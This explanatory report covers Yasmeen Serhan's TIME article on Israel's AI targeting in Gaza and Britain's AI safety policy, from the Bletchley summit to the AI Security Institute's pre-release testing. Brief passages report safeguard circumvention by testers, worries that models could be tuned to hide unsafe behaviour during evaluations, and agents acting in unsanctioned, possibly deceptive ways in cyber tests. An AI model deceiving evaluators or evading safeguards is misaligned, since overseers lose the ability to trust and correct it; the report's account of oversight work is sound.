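# Yasmeen Serhan and Britain's ambition to lead on AI safety

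## Who Yasmeen Serhan is and what Serhan has written about AI

Yasmeen Serhan is an American-British journalist who has been digital features editor at the news agency Reuters since January 2025. Before that, she covered foreign affairs from London for the American magazines The Atlantic and TIME. During that time, the British government set out to lead the world on AI safety, which means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. In November 2023, Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests the most capable AI models. The government at the time held off on imposing new legal duties on the companies that make those models.

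One article on AI certainly carries Serhan's byline. It is about the Israeli military's targeting software in Gaza, and much of it concerns how readily people defer to a machine's recommendations.

### From The Atlantic to Reuters

Serhan comes from Los Altos, California, and studied international relations at the University of Southern California, where she was managing editor of the student newspaper, the Daily Trojan. She joined The Atlantic as an editorial fellow on the news desk in Washington. Roush (2025), in *Reuters hires Serhan as digital features editor*, reports that she helped launch the magazine's London bureau in 2017 as a reporter covering Britain and Europe, and later wrote about global affairs as a staff writer, mostly about populism and nationalism. Roush also mentions Brexit, vaccine nationalism, protest movements and a regular seat on the British politics podcast "Oh God,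 What Now", but not technology. Pieces from 2022 in the aggregator RealClearReligion's archive, *Yasmeen Serhan*, cover subjects including a jailed poet and the Beijing Winter Olympics.

Serhan's beat at TIME was similar. Serhan's author page describes it as foreign affairs, with an emphasis on the future of democracies and rising authoritarianism. The page lists fifteen articles, more than half of them about Israel, Gaza and the wider war in the region. The AI article is part of that war reporting. TIME filed it under world news, and Serhan came to the subject as a foreign correspondent.

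Serhan is an editor at Reuters. USC Dornsife's *Wire News Editor*, a profile from her old university, describes her job as overseeing recurring series on global news and culture, AI, sports and personal finance. She therefore handles articles about AI every week or month, but this doesn't show what she thinks about it, because an editor shapes other people's articles.

### Deferring to the machine in Gaza

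On 18 December 2024, TIME published *How Israel Uses AI in Gaza* (Serhan, 2024), which the author page lists as "Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Draws Scrutiny". The article describes three programs that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel suggests structures where militants may be operating. Lavender picks out people it classes as suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups, from commanders to foot soldiers. "Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracks those people by their phones, often to their homes. The IDF treats their presence at home as confirmation that it has the right person, and the strike that follows may kill the whole family.

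Software of this kind greatly speeds up the making of target lists. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University and former IDF legal adviser, served in a target room between 2010 and 2015. He told Serhan that a team of about 20 intelligence officers then needed around 250 days to gather 200 to 250 targets, and that AI now does the same in a week. That is about 35 times faster, and people spend far less time on each target.

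Most of what is known about how the officers used the names comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist and filmmaker who broke the story in the online magazine +972. Abraham had talked to six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of the Gaza operations. Targeting officers told Abraham that they found themselves deferring to Lavender even though they knew about one in ten of its suggestions was wrong. One officer who authorized strikes remembered spending about 20 seconds confirming a target, which could mean only checking that the person was male. That check would not catch a man whom Lavender had wrongly identified as a militant.

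Serhan's account of this comes from Abraham and his published report, and the 20-second figure is one officer's recollection. The IDF's reply lends the account some weight, though, because it did not specifically dispute either the error rate or the 20 seconds. A spokesperson told TIME that analysts verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the IDF's own directives. In an earlier statement, the military had insisted that Gospel and Lavender only help analysts review existing information and do not select targets autonomously. A senior officer at a conference in Jerusalem called them "glorified Excel sheets", according to Mimran and another person who was there. The descriptions given by the military and by Abraham's officers could both be accurate, since an analyst can sign off on every target as the rules require and still accept the system's output nearly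 every time.

Experts call this automation bias, the habit of presuming that a machine is right unless something proves it wrong. Adil Haque, the executive editor of the national security law blog Just Security, told Serhan that this is a particular problem in war because the law presumes that a person is not a lawful target, and an attacker needs very strong evidence to overturn that presumption. A name on a screen can reverse the presumption in the officer's mind, so that the officer looks for an obvious reason to spare the person. Abraham said that human supervision is not effective if the person is only a "formal rubber stamp" after the machine has in effect decided. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief, had raised a similar worry six months before the war, when he told an Israeli news site that AI might replace people without their noticing.

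It is harder to judge how much of the killing to attribute to the software. Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry, whose count the US and the UN regard as reliable, had recorded more than 44,000 Palestinian deaths by December 2024. Abraham thinks the largest cause of civilian deaths was the decision to bomb private houses systematically. People made that decision, and the targeting programs let the IDF carry it out on a far larger scale. Abraham also reported that officers were allowed to kill 15 to 20 noncombatants for one Hamas soldier and as many as 100 for a commander, compared with zero in earlier conflicts. The IDF did not comment on those numbers.

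Serhan compares this war with an earlier one. In 2021 the IDF fought for 11 days in Gaza, apparently using AI in a war for the first time, and 232 Palestinians died. The head of the UN agency for Palestinians at the time remarked on how sophisticated the strikes had been, and a West Point scholar assessing the newer programs said that more information could improve accuracy. But in 2021 the IDF followed rules at least ostensibly meant to limit civilian deaths, such as dropping a small charge on a roof to warn the people inside. In the later war Israel suspended some of those measures and launched 6,000 airstrikes in five days. Serhan's figures work out to about 21 deaths a day in 2021 and about 100 a day in the later war. Two wars are too few for a firm comparison, and too much else differed between them, but they suggest that the orders people gave mattered at least as much as the tools.

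The rest of the article is about rules. The treaties on armed conflict apply to any weapon, so using data to produce target lists is not in itself illegal. But the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that AI needs a new legal instrument to ensure human control and accountability. Paul Scharre, an American specialist in autonomous weapons, told Serhan that technology was advancing much faster than policy and that the systems seen so far were probably modest compared with those soon to come. Other countries use such systems too. The chief executive of Palantir, an American software firm, had told TIME in 2023 that its software was responsible for most of Ukraine's targeting against Russia. US Senator Peter Welch had proposed a bill requiring the Defense Department to catalog its AI systems, their risks and any sharing of them abroad.

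Serhan makes few judgments in her own voice and words them carefully. She writes that the programs "may help explain the pace" of what she calls the most devastating bombardment campaign of the century. She expects any country with an advanced military to face the same issues soon. She acknowledges that governments seem unlikely to restrict technology that helps their own armed forces, but quotes Alexi Drew, a Red Cross adviser, as saying that they have done so before, with landmines and cluster munitions. The article does not mention British policy, and it would be a stretch to infer from it a view on how Britain should treat AI companies.

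### Who wrote TIME's articles on British AI policy

No article by Serhan on British AI policy, the Bletchley summit or European AI rules has been found. TIME's author page lists only fifteen articles, dated from 18 September to 18 December 2024, so it does not show what she wrote in 2023. The only listed article about British politics explains a complaint by Donald Trump's campaign about the Labour Party and the American election.

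Serhan was a London correspondent for TIME, which followed British AI policy closely, but her colleagues wrote the pieces described here. Astha Rajvanshi wrote the magazine's June 2023 piece on the regulatory ambitions of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. The Week's *Rishi Sunak’s gambit*, a digest of press comment, quotes that piece and credits Rajvanshi. Billy Perrigo reported on the Bletchley summit and judged that it had made limited but meaningful progress, since companies had agreed to give governments early access to their systems but details were light (Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*). Perrigo also wrote the long feature on the Institute that TIME ran on 27 January 2025, and *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), TIME's profile of a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the Institute. Will Henshall covered Sunak's interview with the entrepreneur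 Elon Musk, which took place on a stage in London on the evening the summit closed (Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*).

It is unclear who wrote three other TIME pieces, so it is safest to credit them only to the magazine. The first is a July 2024 article on the new Labour government's plans for AI. The second, *Ian Hogarth* (2023), is about the investor who ran the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that later became the Institute. The third is a profile of Matt Clifford, who led negotiations at the Bletchley summit.

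### Frontier AI and evaluations

Serhan wrote about Lavender, which does one job, but British policy since 2023 has been about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models have many uses. The ones behind chatbots, for example, can draft a letter or write a computer program. The frontier keeps moving. In July 2024 TIME gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as its example of a model powerful enough for the European Union's strictest rules on general-purpose AI. Two years later the Institute was testing the Mythos models of Anthropic, another American developer, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Few companies can afford to compete at this level. Hogarth told TIME in 2023 that developers were spending $100 million on a single training run, the computation that produces a model. His whole Taskforce had £100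 million, then about $126 million.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Hogarth's two early priorities are examples of what testers look for. A model that is good at writing code may also be good at helping someone mount a cyberattack, and a model that knows a lot of biology may make it easier to design and synthesize a dangerous pathogen. Testers set the model tasks of this sort and see how far it gets. They also try to get around the safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to make the model refuse.

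Cavanaugh and Singer compare this testing to crash-testing a car or trialing a new drug. The comparison is fair on timing, since the tests are meant to come before the public gets the product. It is weaker on coverage, because engineers know most of the ways cars crash, while nobody can list everything people will try with a general-purpose model. A test that finds no danger may simply have missed it.

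Outside testers also depend on the developers for access. Companies guard their training data and a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model works. According to TIME, they do so because these are trade secrets that a rival could easily copy, and because a powerful model could do harm in the wrong hands. A government that wants to test a model before its release must therefore either ask the company for access or compel the company to provide it. A company that agrees to such a request makes a voluntary commitment, which it has no legal duty to keep. Compelling access requires binding regulation, which the state can enforce. As of September 2024, TIME reported, the Institute's access to new models depended on voluntary commitments.

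### Five prime ministers

Responsibility for Britain's AI policy has passed between five prime ministers since the start of 2022. Boris Johnson, a Conservative, left office that September. Liz Truss lasted about seven weeks, and Rishi Sunak, also a Conservative, took over in October. The summit and the Institute date from Sunak's time. Labour then won a landslide, and Keir Starmer replaced Sunak on 5 July 2024. On 8 June 2026 Starmer, still prime minister, gave the address published as *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* (Starmer, 2026). Andy Burnham, also of Labour, succeeded him in the week of 20 July 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that nations must urgently rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems.

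## Rishi Sunak's case for British leadership on AI safety

Burnham's appeal to other nations continues a campaign that Rishi Sunak began as prime minister in the spring of 2023. Sunak argued that Britain had the AI talent and companies to be taken seriously, and that it could get the United States and China to join the same talks. Others added that a summit could move faster than the European Union, which was still negotiating its AI law.

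### From Downing Street to the Royal Society

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and that Sunak thought Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion of guardrails. It gives little explanation of why Britain in particular should lead.

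Two weeks later Sunak flew to Washington and announced the summit the day before he met President Biden, as eNCA's *Sunak announces first AI summit, pitching UK role from US* (2023) reported. He also hoped to establish a global AI watchdog in London, according to Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK*. The Week said it was debatable whether a "midsize country" was the right one to oversee AI worldwide, and Sunak "bristled" at the question.

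Sunak (2023) gave a fuller answer on 12 June in *PM London Tech Week speech*. He said Britain had produced 134 "unicorns" (private start-ups worth over $1 billion) in a decade, behind only the US and China. It had four of the world's top ten universities and attracted more technology investment than France and Germany combined. Google had just put its whole AI division under Demis Hassabis, the British head of DeepMind. Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

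DeepMind, the company at the center of this argument, is based in London but belongs to Google. Matt Clifford, Sunak's summit negotiator and a start-up investor, told MPs that DeepMind had "engineered a reverse takeover" of Google's AI work, and said he hoped nobody at Google's Californian headquarters was watching. DeepMind gave Britain researchers to hire and executives to consult, but it didn't give the British government control over what Google built.

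By the autumn, Sunak was talking less about regulation and more about understanding AI. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) explained why governments had to be involved. He said that the only people testing AI models for safety were the companies building them, which were competing to build the best models quickest and lacked the knowledge to judge threats to national security. He conceded that a complete loss of human control was unlikely and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many developers were giving warnings.

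Sunak called the risks of AI grave but resisted passing a new law. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and promised a government institute that would study the models first. He also expected a reputation for safe AI to bring jobs and investment to Britain. His position is coherent, but he did not say how much understanding would be enough to legislate.

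*The UK's bid to be at the centre*, by lawyers at Hogan Lovells, argued like others that the EU's AI Act might become the world's standard if global companies had to comply with it, but that such complex legislation would take time and a summit could shape national rules sooner. Britain did move fast, with less than five months between the announcement in Washington and the meeting at Bletchley Park, and Clifford had spent only ten weeks in the department.

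### What the Bletchley summit produced

The EU and the governments of 28 countries, including the US, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, agreed to the declaration. The UK government published the text and list of participants in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, and that cybersecurity and biotechnology were of special concern. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies to address them. They also agreed to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. They wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged those developers to be open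 about their plans for measuring and reducing dangers.

The declaration sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, no deadline and no penalty, and it gives nobody the job of checking compliance. It says that approaches may differ with national circumstances, so a government could honor it without changing its laws. It also recognizes the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, a phrase close to the British government's name for its policy. It does not mention military use, the subject of Serhan's article.

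Still, agreement on even this much was new. Clifford said in oral evidence on 8 November 2023 that countries had previously disagreed even about what frontier AI was, and that the text had to stay "relatively high-level" to bring China in (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

Sunak (2023) emphasized China's signature in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, given on the closing day. Some had said that Britain should not invite China and others that no agreement with it was possible, and he declared that "both were wrong". China took part in the first day and in a ministers' session on the second. But Britain never intended it to attend a separate session, chaired by Sunak, where "like-minded" governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models before release. Clifford explained that Chinese and Western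 companies did not serve customers in each other's markets, so each side would have to test its own companies' models. Aaron Bell, a Conservative on the committee, pointed out that this could change. Britain had shown that it could get the United States and China to sign a general statement, but it had not tried to get them to accept the same inspections.

The summit also began an international scientific review. Sunak modeled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarizes climate research for governments. The countries at Bletchley would nominate experts, mostly academics without large commercial interests, and Britain would supply a small secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, agreed to chair the panel. It would summarize the science and identify research priorities but not recommend policies. Bell asked whether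 such a report would be out of date at once, given how long 28 countries take to agree. Clifford replied that the next summit would come after six months rather than twelve because of this worry.

Bengio's group published an interim report in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and a second in February 2026. The review has outlasted Sunak's government and continued under several summit hosts, so it is probably the most lasting thing the summit began.

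### The objections

Countries can usually set rules for foreign companies because they have customers those companies cannot afford to lose. The EU has a market like that, and the US has most of the leading AI companies. Critics told Bloomberg that leaving the EU had reduced Britain's influence, and US and EU officials had met in Sweden in May 2023 to discuss AI rules without Britain. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar, doubted that other countries wanted what Britain had to offer. He wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023) that Sunak seemed to have had only limited success with Biden.

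During the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London on 1 November about an American safety institute, days after Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Sunak's need for Biden's backing showed Britain to be the "junior partner". Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked Emran Mian, the civil servant who appeared beside Clifford, whether Britain was behind. The American institute would issue technical guidance to regulators, while Britain had not decided whether its own would. Mian answered that Britain was moving very quickly on safety.

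Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development". Clifford told MPs that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had given British leadership a "full-throated endorsement" at Bletchley, and that Britain had the third-largest group of AI start-ups in the world. Neither reply addresses the small size of Britain's market. That objection is strong against the hope of June 2023 that the world's AI regulation would be based in Britain, but much weaker against the narrower claim that Britain could get people to a meeting, since they came to Bletchley.

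Experts also complained about the agenda, telling Computer Weekly (*Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*) that Sunak was concentrating on speculative catastrophes while AI was already doing real harm. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, wanted more attention to preparing the country at home (Gill and Shepley, 2023, *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*). Reporters also asked Sunak about jobs. He thought it too simple to say that AI would take people's jobs, but accepted that it would affect the labor market, according to LBC's *Sunak* (2023).

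Clifford rejected the split between long-term and short-term dangers because much more powerful models were due within a year. He also denied that the summit had left out bias. In one session, government researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when the wording suggested that the person asking was working class. This harm already existed in 2023, and the demonstration supports Clifford's claim that the summit discussed bias, but it does not show that anyone agreed to act on it. Clifford himself said countries still disagreed about bias, discrimination, unequal economic effects and whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download.

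Clark then asked whether the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting a campaign. Mian did not have the answer and said the department was still considering it. The implied criticism was fair, because a general election was due within about fourteen months.

The agreements were also weak. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked Clifford whether the declaration was binding, he replied, "It is not a treaty". It was a public statement that created no formal obligations. The companies' promise on testing was not binding either, and in theory they could "walk away from it tomorrow". Clifford argued that they had entered into it in good faith, and that putting AI safety on the international agenda was itself an achievement. He also denied that large companies had captured the process, saying that the extra scrutiny fell on them and not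 on small firms.

Clifford had helped to negotiate all this, but Gill (2023), an outside observer, judged the results in almost the same words. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, he put them at the upper end of what had looked plausible two weeks earlier. But he called the aims narrow and thought other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of leading. He was scathing about the interview with Elon Musk, in which Sunak did not challenge Musk's claim that work would become optional. Gill thought that British influence on AI might already have peaked, and that Britain had little chance of leading a regime that included both the US and China and should aim to keep a useful seat at the table.

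### From Seoul to the Paris Call

Gill's forecast has proved fairly accurate. Britain co-hosted the next summit with South Korea in May 2024. It signed the Seoul Declaration with nine other countries and the EU, and sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on frontier safety. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration about six months earlier, attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

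Clifford had told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two meetings as AI safety summits. France instead held an "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed its declaration, but Britain and the US refused. Keir Starmer's government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. That is a respectable reason for a country that cares about safety, but refusing also left Britain outside the main agreement of a series it had founded only fifteen months earlier. At India's "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026, Britain, the US and China all endorsed the declaration, which was again voluntary.

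Sunak had by then become a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. He took both jobs in October 2025 and said he would give the fees to a charity he had founded with his wife. Anthropic's chief executive was one of the three he had met in May 2023, and both companies had joined the testing session at Bletchley. Anything he says now about how governments should treat AI developers has to be read with those jobs in mind.

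Other governments took the initiative during 2026. Finland led a declaration calling for AI to remain under human control, which Britain had not signed by 22 September (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). In October, Breese wrote that the British government presented itself as a global leader while struggling to agree on how far its rules should go (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

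On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Published lists of the signatories differ on whether Britain signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, not including Britain, and says the statement is open to new endorsements. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists the same six. But the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted on 10 November, lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Burnham's office reported that he had joined the discussion, and did not mention a signature.

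The Dutch list is probably later than the Canadian one. Its text includes the word "verification" in a passage where the Canadian version does not, and the host's own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also includes it. Britain therefore very likely signed, but too late for the first list.

The Paris Call places more demands on companies than the Bletchley Declaration did. Developers promise to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training, and to support independent testing where appropriate. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The text still sets no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The US, China and Google, which owns DeepMind, did not sign. The signatories credit earlier work at Seoul and in the G7 but do not mention Bletchley.

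Britain's next chance to lead is its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the US and China. Burnham told the Paris meeting that AI would be at the top of the agenda and offered the Institute's expertise, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants common safeguards agreed there before it introduces an AI law at home. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, supports using the presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but warns that Britain needs American and Chinese support. Sunak got both countries to sign in 2023 by asking very little of them. Burnham would be asking for more, and President Trump told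 foreign leaders in November 2026 that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation".

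## The AI Safety Institute and whether voluntary testing is enough

The AI Safety Institute, whose expertise Burnham is offering abroad, grew out of a small team that Sunak's government set up in April 2023, before Sunak announced any summit. Burnham called the Institute "a global asset" in November 2026 and credited Sunak, according to a transcript published by Labour MP Liam Byrne (Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). But the Institute still needs the developer's consent to test a model before release, and it cannot stop the release whatever it finds.

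### From one researcher to an institute

In June 2023 the government made Ian Hogarth chair of the £100 million Taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. It modelled the team on the Covid-era Vaccine Taskforce and promised Hogarth the same "agility and delegated authority", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The team was still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Treasury controlled its spending, like the rest of the department's, and ministers answered for it in Parliament.

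Hogarth found one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. Rajkumar had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth described a team with more than 50 years of combined experience in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023). Combined experience is a flattering measure, since Rajkumar alone had three years, but the hiring was fast. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By May 2024 the Institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

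Hogarth first had to resolve a conflict of interest, because he was an early investor in Anthropic, whose models the team was going to test. The terms of his appointment required him to sell such holdings. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and perhaps $900 billion by mid-2026, and Hogarth has called the decision "expensive".

At the Bletchley summit the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. It kept the research and testing, while the department took back the job of finding uses for AI in public services. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers promised to maintain funding at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade if the need remained. They also said the Institute would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe" or have responsibility for decisions about release.

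### What the companies promised and what they gave

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street in May 2023 and each agreed to let the government test new models before release, as Billy Perrigo reported in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sunak announced this in June as "early or priority access". By September Hogarth was calling it "deep model access". Neither phrase had an agreed technical meaning, and Downing Street officials were still trying to work out what the companies had offered.

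At Bletchley, eleven countries and the leading developers, now including Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The agreement did not settle the terms of access. The companies had made their earlier pledge to the Taskforce, and the government wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the Institute.

The government had asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused, partly because other governments would then ask too. Officials then realized that they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat window. They dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. According to TIME, they also concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, said it would ask for weights again, "more intensely",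 if its work required them.

The Institute tested 16 models in its first year. TIME could name three that the Institute had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So the companies had at least partly kept their promise, though on much narrower terms than the word "deep" suggested.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Once a developer agrees to a test, the testers connect to the model on the developer's own computers. Some researchers worried that a company watching the tests might adjust its model to hide unsafe behavior and pass. As a compromise, the companies keep no logs of the tests and do not make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers type no classified information into the model. They ask about harmless substitutes instead. Irving gave the example of asking about a harmless virus, reasoning that a model able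 to give expert help with that could do the same for a dangerous one.

The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the model's ability to act without supervision, the strength of its safeguards, and effects on people such as manipulation. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* describes three methods. In automated tests, the model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick measure of its abilities. Specialists in a particular threat then work through realistic scenarios with it. The Institute also runs "human uplift" studies, which resemble drug trials. Novices or computer science students use the model, and researchers measure whether it makes them better at a potentially harmful task. These studies come closest to measuring what a government needs to know, because a model can do well on exam questions and still be of little help to a beginner.

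The score also depends on how much computing power the testers allow. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the usual caps changed the difficulty of the tasks that an AI agent (a model that takes a series of actions by itself) could complete. A low cap can therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

The Institute shares its results with the developer and certain government agencies, but often not with the public, because it holds back material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons. It does sometimes publish findings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared what Mythos could do in a cyberattack, and the Institute published its own findings six days after the announcement.

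When testers find a problem, they tell the developer, which decides what to do. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, quotes Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, as saying that companies "try to fix it" and report back. The Institute cannot order a repair or a delay, and it often does not disclose whether a company acted on its findings. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Claude and Gemini. Both are on the market, so evidently a product can be sold despite a serious flaw.

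Irving told TIME that a good test result cannot "confidently rule out all risks". He said only the companies could run some of the experiments needed, at least with the access the Institute had then.

### Money, staff and findings

By May 2026 the Institute had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million that year. The British figure probably covers several years, so the true gap is smaller than it looks, but still large. Staff below the senior ranks earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. The November 2026 Budget provided another £500 million, but according to the Prime Minister's Office, that money must cover cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the kind of testing the Institute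 does. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the Institute had tested more than 30 models.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a sharp rise in AI models' hacking ability. In late 2023, models could complete 9% of the cyber tasks that the Institute rates as apprentice level. By December 2025 they could complete 50%, and one model had completed tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience.

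Progress has since sped up. The Institute also measures the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete by itself. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months (AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The length would almost triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though the Institute does not know whether this is the start of a new trend. These figures come from a narrow set of tasks, and real networks have defenders who respond.

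Safeguards have improved more slowly than the models' abilities. Some developers' safeguards now take far more effort to get around, but the quality varies widely, and the AI Security Institute has found a way past every system it has tested, as Computer Weekly reported. Safeguards also matter less once anyone can download an equally capable model. In 2026, the Institute found that the best downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Testing a closed model before release therefore gives a government only a few months' warning.

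On loss of control, the UK government wrote in December 2025 that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior in the Institute's tests (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). But in the summer of 2026, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models behaved in "unsanctioned" and possibly deceptive ways during routine cyber testing, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026).

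### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". The government added that the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, called the change a clear move away from the government's earlier caution.

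Kyle also said that the Institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with the founding paper. In 2023 the government had named four priorities for testing, one of which was harm to society, including biased outputs, discrimination, invasions of privacy and damage to trust in institutions. It planned to draw on outside bodies for this work, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on people and society. The demonstration of class bias at Bletchley was this kind of research. After February 2025 the Institute's focus no longer included bias, which can keep someone from getting a job or a loan without threatening national security.

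The Institute kept the rest of its agenda. Its December 2025 trends report covers autonomous behavior, safeguards and human influence as well as weapons and hacking, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The Institute also published a large study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, which found that they can shift political opinions. In a letter dated 29 November 2026, the Institute's directors warned Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed how uncertain this was (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham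 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

That letter is evidence that the body that wrote it had not given up on safety. Critics are right that Britain downgraded its work on bias and discrimination, but it did not downgrade its work on catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

### Does the Institute need legal powers?

Defenders of the Institute build on Sunak's argument at the Royal Society that only the companies were testing their models, and that they could not judge threats to national security. The companies also had no common standard for testing, and nobody outside could check the results. Hogarth's Taskforce warned in 2023 of companies "marking their own homework", and Sunak was still using the phrase in 2026. Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology officer, told TIME that a public body that genuinely represents people should make decisions about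 the technology.

Defenders also argue that cooperation is effective and fast. The Institute tested a model before release within a year of the Downing Street meeting, without waiting for Parliament. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, the Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has argued that working directly with developers lets them fix weaknesses before a system is widely used. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

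Critics reply that the Institute depends on the companies it tests, because it has to stay on good terms with them and learns only what they choose to show. Its researchers get no information about how developers train the leading models. Perrigo wrote that from one angle the Institute could look like a "taxpayer-funded helper" to very rich companies that release dangerous products on their own authority. Irving did not really dispute the dependence, saying that the Institute wanted to preserve its relationships and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

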